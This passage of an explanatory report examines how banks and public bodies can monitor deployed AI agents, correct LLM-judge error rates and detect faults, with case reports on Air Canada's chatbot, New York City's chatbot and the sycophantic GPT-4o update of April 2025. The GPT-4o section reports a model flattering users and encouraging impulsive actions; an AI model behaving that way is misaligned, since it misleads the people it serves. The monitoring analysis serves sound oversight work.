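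A government can remove a model with no such notice. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The department had lifted the restrictions by 30 June after a national-security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

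Fable 5 was new at the time, so few banks can have depended on it, but any that did would have had to manage without it for 19 days. They could not have prepared by reading the rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed a framework for advanced models in August but did not publish it.

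### What a tested fallback requires

A *fallback* is a service that takes over when the normal one is unavailable. Unlike rollback, it must work even if the previous model no longer exists. An older Claude model would probably have been enough in June, because the order concerned two particular models. To survive the loss of a whole provider, a bank needs a model from another company, or an open-weight model on machines it controls.

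The fallback model has to pass the same regression test as the main model, with its own instructions if necessary. Verint rejected two candidate models because they could not reliably produce the output format its software needed. A third model did so only after the developers added examples to the instructions. A bank that discovered such a problem during an outage would have a working model that its software could not use. Each policy change also has to reach the fallback, or it will give customers outdated rules when it takes over.

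The bank must have contracts, security checks, permission to process customer data and enough capacity for full traffic in place before it needs the fallback. Regular drills are the best way to check this. The bank could send a small share of conversations to the fallback every day and switch all traffic to it for an hour every few months.

Some customers will be halfway through a request when the switch happens. For example, a customer may have confirmed a withdrawal from a loan, and the old model may have called `process_withdrawal` but not yet replied. The harness should check the loan's status in the database and add it to the new model's input, so that the model doesn't have to infer from the transcript whether the loan is cancelled. The harness should also ensure that a repeated call cannot cancel or refund anything twice.

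The last resort is a service without a language model. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, recommend that insurers have procedures for returning to non-AI workflows when a model malfunctions. For the loan assistant, that could be a "Cancel my loan" form that checks the deadline in ordinary code, with staff handling everything else. If staff can handle only a tenth of the usual conversations, the bank has to decide in advance which to take first. Requests with a legal deadline should take priority, because a borrower on day 14 cannot wait until the model is restored.

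## Field studies of monitoring in live services

Tests before a release cover only the requests that testers thought of. An institution therefore also needs *monitoring*, which means collecting and examining data from the live service to check whether the agent still works as intended. Much of the evidence on how institutions do this comes from asking people about their work, which is weaker evidence than controlled experiments provide.

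### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the difficulties that practitioners describe. The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal officials (33 attended), one for outside experts (26) and one for NIST's AI consortium (157). The team also reviewed 87 papers and sorted the material from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring. These would apply to a bank's loan assistant roughly as follows.

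| Category | What the bank might ask |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still accept withdrawals on day 13 and refuse them on day 15? |
| Operational | Does it answer promptly, and can it reach the loan database? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand its replies? |
| Security | Is anyone tricking it into revealing another customer's data? |
| Compliance | Does it give every notice the law requires? |
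| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of borrowers lose money because of how it treats them? |

The attendees often lacked *ground truth*, meaning reliably correct answers against which to check the agent's behaviour. In a live service, these answers may arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. For a late refusal, for example, the missing fact may be the date the customer's papers arrived.

Logs were another obstacle, because each part of a distributed system keeps its own, and someone has to combine them before a monitor can evaluate a whole conversation.

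Responsibility was also unclear. One attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another did not know the plan for responding when a monitor detected an anomaly. At a bank, the operations team might notice more wrong refusals, but only the compliance team can change the manual and only the provider can change the model. Attendees also disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor and how large a deviation should trigger a review.

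Workshops can reveal that a problem exists, but they cannot establish how common it is or which remedy works, and nobody in these workshops inspected a running service. The centre chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops. In the largest, about 84 of the 157 people described themselves as academic researchers and only about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI (they could choose several roles). The hosts took notes instead of recording, so the quotations are approximate. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which could mean that researchers neglect the subject or that the workshops attracted people who care about it.

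### How much institutions check, and who does it

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, but only 16% (about 17 firms) used them for automated customer communications. Another 18% planned to do so within a year.

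Of these firms, 94% had a firm-wide policy on AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. At least four in ten therefore had a policy without reporting ongoing monitoring. Some of the firms that did not report it may use agents only to help staff with drafts, so these figures do not measure the share of customer-facing agents that run without ongoing monitoring. The regulators caution that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole industry.

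The need for human approval is one common trigger for intervention. In the UK survey, 22% of firms had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions, while 46% had agents that could act alone within fixed rules. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in live or pilot use between April and November 2025. The team included researchers from the University of California, Berkeley and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules. The respondents were not a random sample, and even if they had been, so few answered that the true share relying on human checks could plausibly lie between 57%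 and 86%.

The interviews give more detail on which cases go to a person. Every team that used a model judge paired it with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts read the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample matters because a judge can assign high confidence to a wrong assessment. Teams could not always check responses quickly. For an agent that helped clinicians obtain insurance approval, the real feedback came as financial losses or delays for patients.

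Both surveys count firms or systems, so neither shows what share of conversations people read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives such figures, but for AI companies' own agents doing internal work. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, people read at most about one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions received further review. A bank has far fewer conversations and could read a much larger share, but the figures show how quickly that share falls as an institution runs more agents.

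### Ways to watch live traffic

The simplest method is to have employees read randomly selected conversations. Every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of the sample with violations is an unbiased estimate of the true rate. Readers may also notice problems that nobody had defined. But reading 500 conversations at five minutes each takes about 42 hours.

Ordinary code can check every action in the log. For a loan assistant, it would recompute the deadline for each cancellation. If the stored dates are right, this finds every late cancellation, including any the agent told the customer it had not made. Wrong refusals are harder to find because a refusal leaves no tool call to check. The code can still narrow the search by listing conversations in which the agent looked up a loan on days 1 to 14 and did not cancel it, for staff to read.

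A model judge can also read all the messages and assess things that code cannot, such as whether a reply misled someone, but the bank's figures will then include its mistakes.

Complaints and *escalations* (requests that go from the agent to staff) are easy to count, but they are a distorted sample. Customers will not complain if the agent improperly cancelled their loan as a favour, or if they never learn that a refusal was wrong. Attendees at the NIST workshops similarly said that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A falling escalation rate may mean that the agent is solving more problems, or that it has stopped offering to transfer customers to staff.

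*Probe questions* are fixed requests that the bank sends to its own live agent on a schedule, using test accounts for which it knows the right answer. If a new manual breaks the rule for late papers, a daily probe about late papers can reveal the error within a day. Probes can also reveal changes in a hosted model. They do not detect changes in customers, because the probes stay the same when customers start to argue more.

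### Finding 1,000 violations in a million conversations

The OCC's framework for examiners covers both average results and rare, harmful events. The two need different methods because an agent that handles a million conversations a year could break a rule in 1,000 of them and still have a violation rate of only 0.1%.

If an agent commits violations in 0.1% of conversations, staff who read 500 at random have a 61% chance (0.999<sup>500</sup>) of finding none. If they find exactly one, their best estimate is 0.2%, twice the true rate. A bank that read 500 conversations every year could easily report no violations one year and an apparent jump in violations the next, even if the agent hadn't changed.

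Suppose a model judge reads all one million conversations. It catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean conversations, which would be a good result for a difficult policy.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean conversation | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flag in twelve marks a real violation. A manager who counted every flag as a violation would put the violation rate at 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Clean conversations outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false flags than correct ones. The judge is still useful, because a person who reads flagged conversations will find a violation about 80 times as often as one who reads conversations at random.

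### Correcting the judge's count

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. Let *θ* be the true violation rate, *q*<sub>1</sub> the share of violations that the judge catches, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share of clean conversations that it passes. The share it flags is then

*p* = *θq*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>).

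Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1) = (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.001.

The formula recovers the true rate of 0.1% only because the example supplies the judge's exact error rates. A real bank has to estimate them from human-labelled conversations. If it put the false-flag rate, the share of clean conversations wrongly flagged, at 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would give 0.21%. At 1.1%, the result would be slightly below zero. Even 38,000 labelled clean conversations would pin down the false-flag rate only to within about 0.1 percentage points, which is too imprecise to measure a true rate of 0.1%.

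Researchers have mostly studied such corrections for common events. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates true rates between 10% and 90%, where an error of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters.

When violations are rare, it is better to have staff check the flagged conversations. Suppose they read a random 500 of the 10,890 flagged conversations and confirm 41 violations, or 8.2%. At that rate, there would be about 893 real violations among all the flagged conversations, with a 95% range of roughly 630 to 1,150. The bank no longer needs to know the false-flag rate, because the estimate is based on violations that staff have confirmed.

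The judge missed 100 violations among the 989,110 conversations it did not flag, so a random sample of 500 of those conversations would almost certainly contain none. By the rule of three, a sample of 500 with no violations is compatible with nearly 6,000 missed violations. The bank can reduce this uncertainty by reading more of the conversations that the judge rated doubtful but did not flag, since missed violations are probably concentrated there.

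The bank can also estimate how many violations the judge misses by using violations found in other ways. If staff confirmed 50 violations from complaints and the judge had flagged 45 of them, the judge probably catches about 90%, with a plausible range of 78% to 97%. Dividing 900 confirmed flags by 0.9 gives an estimated total of 1,000 violations. This assumes that the judge is equally good at catching violations customers never complain about, which is doubtful for improper favours. The bank can test this by writing conversations that contain improper favours and adding them to the judge's input.

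### When the judge changes

A judge is a language model with its own instructions, so everything that can alter the agent can alter the judge too. A slight change in the judge can look worse in the flag count than a serious failure of the agent. If an update raises the judge's false-flag rate from 1% to 1.2%, the number of flags rises 18%, from 10,890 to 12,888. If the agent's violations doubled instead, from 1,000 to 2,000, and the judge stayed the same, the number of flags would rise only 8%, to 11,780.

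The opposite error is more dangerous. If violations doubled just as an update halved the share that the judge catches, it would still catch 900, and the bank's figures would hardly change.

The judge can also become less accurate even if the bank doesn't change it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction for the judge's errors can fail when live responses differ from the ones people labelled, or when the bank reuses one model's correction for another. For example, a judge that the bank checked on the old agent's brief refusals may misclassify a new agent's long, friendly ones.

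The bank should store the judge's model version and instructions with every verdict. It should also keep a set of labelled conversations, regularly add recent ones, and retest the judge on them after any change to either model. When it replaces the judge, it can run both versions on the same week's traffic and have people read the conversations where the two versions disagree.

### Control charts

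A rate that rises from one week to the next may have risen by chance. A *control chart*, which factories have used since the 1920s, helps staff decide when to investigate. They plot the rate for each period and draw limits three standard deviations above and below its usual average. If the usual rate is *p* and each period has *n* conversations, the limits are

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A million conversations a year is about 2,740 a day. If the agent normally passes 8% of them to staff, the limits for the daily rate are 6.4% and 9.6%. With no real change, the rate would fall outside these limits about once a year, so a day at 11% deserves attention.

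Charts work less well for rare violations, and how well they work depends heavily on what staff plot. For example, a faulty edit to the manual might raise the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, or about 58 violations a week.

| What staff plot each week | Usual count | Alarm at | Average time to alarm | Violations by then | Reading time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in 500 random conversations | 0.5 | 3 | 5.2 weeks | 300 | 42 hours |
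| All the judge's flags, unchecked | 209 | 253 | 3.5 weeks | 200 | None |
| Flags that a person has confirmed | 17 | 30 | 1 week | 58 | 17 hours |

The judge reviews every conversation, but if nobody checks its flags, it detects the fault not much sooner than a review of 500 random conversations. It raises so many false flags that tripling the violations increases the total only from 209 to 244. When people check the flags, they find the fault within a week and spend less than half as much time reading as they would on the random sample. The random sample is still worth keeping, perhaps at a smaller size, to catch kinds of violations that the judge never flags.

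A *cumulative sum* chart detects small, sustained increases. Each week, staff add the number of violations they found to a running total and subtract a fixed allowance, setting the total to zero if it would fall below that. With the random sample of 500 and an allowance of 1, weekly counts of 2, 1, 2 and 2 give totals of 1, 1, 2 and 3. An alarm set at 3 would sound in the fourth week, although no single week reached the ordinary chart's limit. When the violation rate triples, this chart takes slightly longer on average to raise an alarm (5.7 weeks), but it gives a false alarm only about once in 174 weeks, compared with once in 69 for the ordinary chart.

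These figures again assume independent conversations, which Pan and colleagues warn is often wrong for live data. Payday, a marketing campaign or an outage can lead many customers to make similar requests at once. The bank should therefore base its limits on the variation it has observed. If the variance of its weekly counts is twice what the formula predicts, the limits need to be about 1.4 times as wide, and alarms will come later.

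A control chart also cannot detect a fault that was there from the start. If an agent has always refused customers with late papers, its refusal rate will be steady and the chart will show nothing unusual.

### Reviewers who approve by reflex

Most of these methods end with human review, and people read less carefully when they rarely find anything. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a target in cluttered images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did. Reading transcripts is a different task, so these percentages do not apply directly. But in the example above, violations make up 8% of flagged conversations and 0.1% of randomly sampled ones, so a reviewer could easily get into the habit of clicking "no problem".

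People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by showing 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. An employee who approves an agent's proposed refusal is in a similar position, particularly if the agent gives a fluent reason for it.

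Too many warnings can instead lead staff to dismiss them by reflex. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so dismissing them was often sensible. But staff who repeatedly dismiss false alerts may start dismissing new ones without reading them, including those that matter.

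*BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that human checking was failing to keep up with AI in regulated firms. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board were also questioning human checking, and thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. Overall accountability is a reasonable legal principle, but an accountable executive still needs a way to find out when the agent is refusing the wrong customers.

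If an agent is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of its proposals, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Reading time is better evidence, because an employee who approves a 600-word conversation in five seconds has not read it. The bank can mix conversations with known violations into the queue and count how many each reviewer catches, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-ray screens. This also helps by making violations less rare. For a sample of cases, reviewers can record their own decision before they see the agent's.

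### From failure to discovery

The control-chart table gives best-case delays, which hold only if staff examine each week's data promptly and recognise every violation they read. Real failures can take longer to find, even at companies with large technical teams.

Anthropic's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the company's servers in 2025. The first fault began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August spread it to many more requests, and user complaints grew. The company began to release a fix on 4 September, nearly a month after the fault began. Its evaluations had not captured the problem that users were reporting, and its privacy rules limited how far engineers could look into users' conversations.

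A fault in a bank's rules may stay hidden longer than one that causes slow or garbled replies, because a polite but wrong refusal does not annoy people at once. The borrower whom the agent wrongly refused on 18 March did not complain until September. If the bank relied on complaints, it would have refused other customers with late papers for six months before it had any reason to check for the fault.

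An institution can measure this delay by recording, for each confirmed violation, when the fault began, when a monitor first detected it, when a person recognised it and when the fix took effect. If there is a long gap between the start of the fault and the first signal, the institution needs better detection. If the signal sat unnoticed on a dashboard for three weeks, the institution needs to assign someone to check the dashboard.

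### Whether monitoring reduces harm

There is little direct evidence that monitoring protects customers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from companies and other practitioners. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in a live service. Evaluations rarely measured outcomes for people or businesses. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from practitioners' material and vendors' claims.

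No source in the review reports monitoring a whole system, from the incoming data through the model, the agent's actions and the servers to the effect on the business. Without such monitoring, it is harder to trace a bad outcome to its cause. Existing tools mostly automate observation, detection and notification, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alarms and responding to them.

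The harm that monitoring prevents depends on how quickly staff correct a fault as well as how quickly they detect it. In the example of the faulty manual, checking the judge's flags exposed the fault after one week instead of five. If staff restored the old manual at once, customers would suffer about 58 violations instead of 300, a reduction of roughly 80%. If staff then needed four weeks to find the cause and agree on a correction, customers would suffer about 290 violations instead of 530, a reduction of less than half. Checking the flags would prevent no violations if nobody had the authority to change the manual.

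A bank could test the benefit of monitoring by introducing it for one product or region at a time, in random order, and comparing customers' outcomes before and after. It would need to measure outcomes the same way throughout, such as by having staff periodically check a random sample of withdrawal requests against the original loan records, without knowing which products have monitoring. The monitor's own count of violations would be unsuitable because a new monitor finds violations that previously went unnoticed, so the count may rise even as the true number falls.

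## Case reports of failures in deployed services

The borrower with the late papers is a made-up example, and most of the failures described so far happened in tests. Tribunals, auditors, journalists and providers have also documented failures in deployed services. Their accounts can include details that experiments lack, such as who noticed the fault, what evidence existed and who was held responsible.

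### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction on 17 November, but the airline refused.

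The dispute reached British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

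Moffatt's evidence of the conversation was a screenshot. After receiving it in February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. But the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and provided no copy of the contract terms it relied on and no evidence of the correct fare. Rivers therefore rejected the contract defence and accepted the fare of about C$380 per flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

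A complete chat log would probably not have changed the ruling, because nobody disputed the chatbot's words. But Air Canada could have used logs of other conversations to check whether it owed money to other bereaved customers who had received the same advice. Auditability is therefore the clearest failure. Air Canada may have kept better records than it gave the tribunal, but the tribunal could not use them.

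The case is weaker evidence about consistency and control over time. Rivers could not establish whether the chatbot followed a script or used a language model, so it may have given every customer who asked the same wrong answer. If the airline had changed its policy without updating the chatbot, control over time also failed, but the decision does not record when the chatbot's answer and the policy began to differ.

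### New York City's business chatbot

In March 2024, a month after the Air Canada decision, the head of New York City's small-business department mentioned the case during a panel discussion of the city's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." The city had launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions using information from more than 2,000 official web pages.

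On 29 March 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY reported that New York City's chatbot had given them unlawful advice, including that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The city kept the service online and added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the chatbot's answer to a reporter was still that people could use it for professional business advice.

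A lawyer had asked the chatbot whether tenants could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and it answered no. When the journalists asked the same question twice in the same words, both answers were very different from the one the lawyer received. They suspected that the city was changing the chatbot, but random sampling could also explain the difference. Without access to the city's records, they could not tell which explanation was correct.

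The New York City Comptroller's auditors later examined some of those records. Their *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a test in which they asked whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from its property line. The chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It also failed to help with a request about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered in detail about a "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The auditors warned that such sensitivity could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

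The city's technology agency claimed that more than 95% of the chatbot's responses were accurate. The auditors objected that the agency had divided by the number of recorded prompts, not the number of questions people had asked. Using the number of questions, they put accuracy in August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. The agency's production report for that month recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors had found some with a simple test. A reviewer who grades each answer separately can easily miss inconsistency, because it appears only when someone compares two answers to the same question.

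The auditors and the agency also drew opposite conclusions from the same customer feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative. The agency divided the negative ratings by the total number of answers and got about 2.25%, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how many customers the chatbot failed, because only about 3% of answers received a rating and dissatisfied people may be more likely to give one.

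The agency acknowledged that the chatbot's answers varied and said this was in the nature of generative AI. It nevertheless disagreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations, which covered the wider website project as well as the chatbot. One was to test the chatbot systematically for inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The agency replied that it already did this, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

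The city closed the service because of a budget gap. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed closing it to save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first article about its unlawful advice.

The chatbot was inconsistent, giving different answers both when a question was repeated exactly and when it was reworded. It was only partly auditable, because the agency kept records but left an important fault out of its summaries. The city had enough control to edit the chatbot and switch it off, but it seems to have lacked a rule for how serious errors had to be before it did so.

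### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early use and customer feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

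OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release the update in unusual detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

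The update passed OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small group of customers who tried it also seemed to like it, but this was poor evidence that it wasn't sycophantic, because people often enjoy flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

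OpenAI had some control, since it chose the change, noticed the fault within days and reversed it. Businesses that relied on ChatGPT's model had less. Since August 2024, developers had been able to request the model as `chatgpt-4o-latest`, an *alias*, or name that the provider can point to a new version at any time. The Decoder reported at the time of the rollback that this alias still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. A service using it could therefore have received the April update, and then the rollback, without any change to its own software.

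Willison (2025) had warned a month earlier that building on the alias was risky because it changed without notice. Services that had pinned a dated version of GPT-4o probably avoided the update. OpenAI's account covers ChatGPT and does not mention outside services, so it provides no evidence that any bank or its customers were harmed.

A bank that used the alias would still have lost control over how its agent behaved over time. An unusually agreeable model might give in when a late borrower asks for an exception. The bank would not have chosen that change and would have had no reliable way to notice it.

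OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT, test for sycophancy before release, and treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Two post-mortems from Anthropic

A *post-mortem* is a company's technical account of its own failure. Anthropic's post-mortem on its server faults of August and September 2025 is useful because it explains why ordinary evaluations missed the faults. The models had not changed, but three separate errors affected how the company's machines ran them.

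The first error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Once a customer's request had reached the wrong server, their later messages were likely to go there too, so some customers had a much worse experience than the average. The second error occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English conversation might contain Thai characters.

The third error's history began in December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that its software for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. In the earlier loan example, this would remove "cannot" and leave "can", whereas a bank would expect that setting to select "cannot". Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed another fault, in the method for finding the most likely tokens.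 This fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Evaluations missed these errors partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and may still give the right final answer. The faults were also hard to detect because they affected a small share of requests. On a 500-question benchmark that a model normally answers with 90% accuracy, the score would fall by about 0.7 points if 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and all of those failed. Chance alone typically moves such a score by 1.3 points.

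Larger numbers of affected requests could also go unnoticed. Even at the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the average score would fall by only 1.6 points if those requests failed 10 percentage points more often than usual. A test that bypasses the faulty routing cannot detect the problem, however many questions it contains. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and that it has developed more sensitive tests.

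Anthropic's staff did not immediately link the jump in complaints on 29 August to a routine change the company made that day in how it distributed traffic. This was a failure of control over time, because the company did not recognise the effects of its own change. Customers also received unequal treatment depending on which server handled their messages.

A bank that used Claude during those weeks would have had trouble auditing its conversations. It could find every conversation from the period but could not tell from the post-mortem which ones had gone to a faulty server, because the post-mortem lists the affected models and dates but not the individual requests. The bank's exposure also depended on where it bought the model. Misrouted requests to Sonnet 4 peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

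A later case involved only the harness, the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent from March and April 2026 to three harness changes. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but an error cleared it again on every turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The third was an instruction to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words.

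The instruction to shorten replies had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. This is good evidence that an edit meant only to shorten replies can make an agent worse at its work. A bank that asks its assistant for shorter answers should retest the assistant's decisions as well as its tone.

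Human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff did not catch the memory fault. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only on internal systems, had made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic responded by having more employees use the exact version customers receive and running a broad set of tests on each model whenever the company changes the agent's instructions. It also reset usage limits for all subscribers.

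### Canada's tax chatbot and American veterans' hospitals

A bad answer from a chatbot is not always a failure of consistency, auditability or control. In October 2025, Canada's Auditor General reported that Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, had answered two of six test questions accurately. Other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). Charlie was rule-based, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so it may well have given every taxpayer who asked the same question the same wrong answer.

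Six questions are far too few to measure the accuracy of a chatbot that has answered millions. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random, two correct answers out of six would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* also reports on 167 calls to the agency's staff, who accurately answered only 17% of general questions about individual taxes. The chatbot was inadequate, but a taxpayer who telephoned instead might have done no better.

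The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings and expanded the source material for a newer, generative chatbot from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000, according to its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). The added pages may help the chatbot answer more questions, but they are not evidence that its answers are correct. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database quotes the agency as conceding that it would need to do further work to determine precisely how many questions this chatbot had answered correctly.

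A similar gap in American veterans' hospitals could affect patients' safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs gives staff two general-purpose chat tools for drafting clinical notes and summarising patients' care, and the tools' errors can enter patients' records. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the department's inspector general (VA OIG), found that the hospitals had no way to identify which records staff had written with AI. If a faulty prompt led to the same omission in many patients' notes, investigators who found one could not readily find the others.

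The department's handling of its chat tools was a clear failure of auditability. It had classed another tool, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact, and therefore required testing and monitoring. It did not apply those safeguards to the chat tools, although staff used the chat tools for similar work. Officials compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text. The health service has agreed to develop guidance and quality checks, with a target date of April 2027.

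### What case reports can establish

One documented case proves that a failure can happen. After *Moffatt*, a company cannot reasonably dismiss the risk of having to pay for its chatbot's mistakes. A good post-mortem can also explain how a failure happened, which helps other institutions look for the same weakness. Anthropic's reports, for example, give a bank specific reasons to test through the same servers and software its customers use.

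Case reports cannot establish how often failures happen, because they rarely include the number of conversations that went well. Moffatt's screenshot shows one wrong answer from the airline's chatbot, but not how many others it gave. Journalists also look for questions likely to produce striking errors, so the share of bad answers in their tests would overstate the rate for ordinary customers.

A service that publishes its totals provides much better evidence of how often failures occur. The Government of Canada (2025) reports three trials of AI Answers, a service for questions about government programmes. People asked 7,851 questions, and experts evaluated the answers to 30% of them. Accuracy rose from 94% in the first trial to 96.7% in the third. If the evaluated answers were typical, roughly 350 answers were wrong across the three trials. Any of these could have become an embarrassing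 news story, even though the service was right about 95% of the time.

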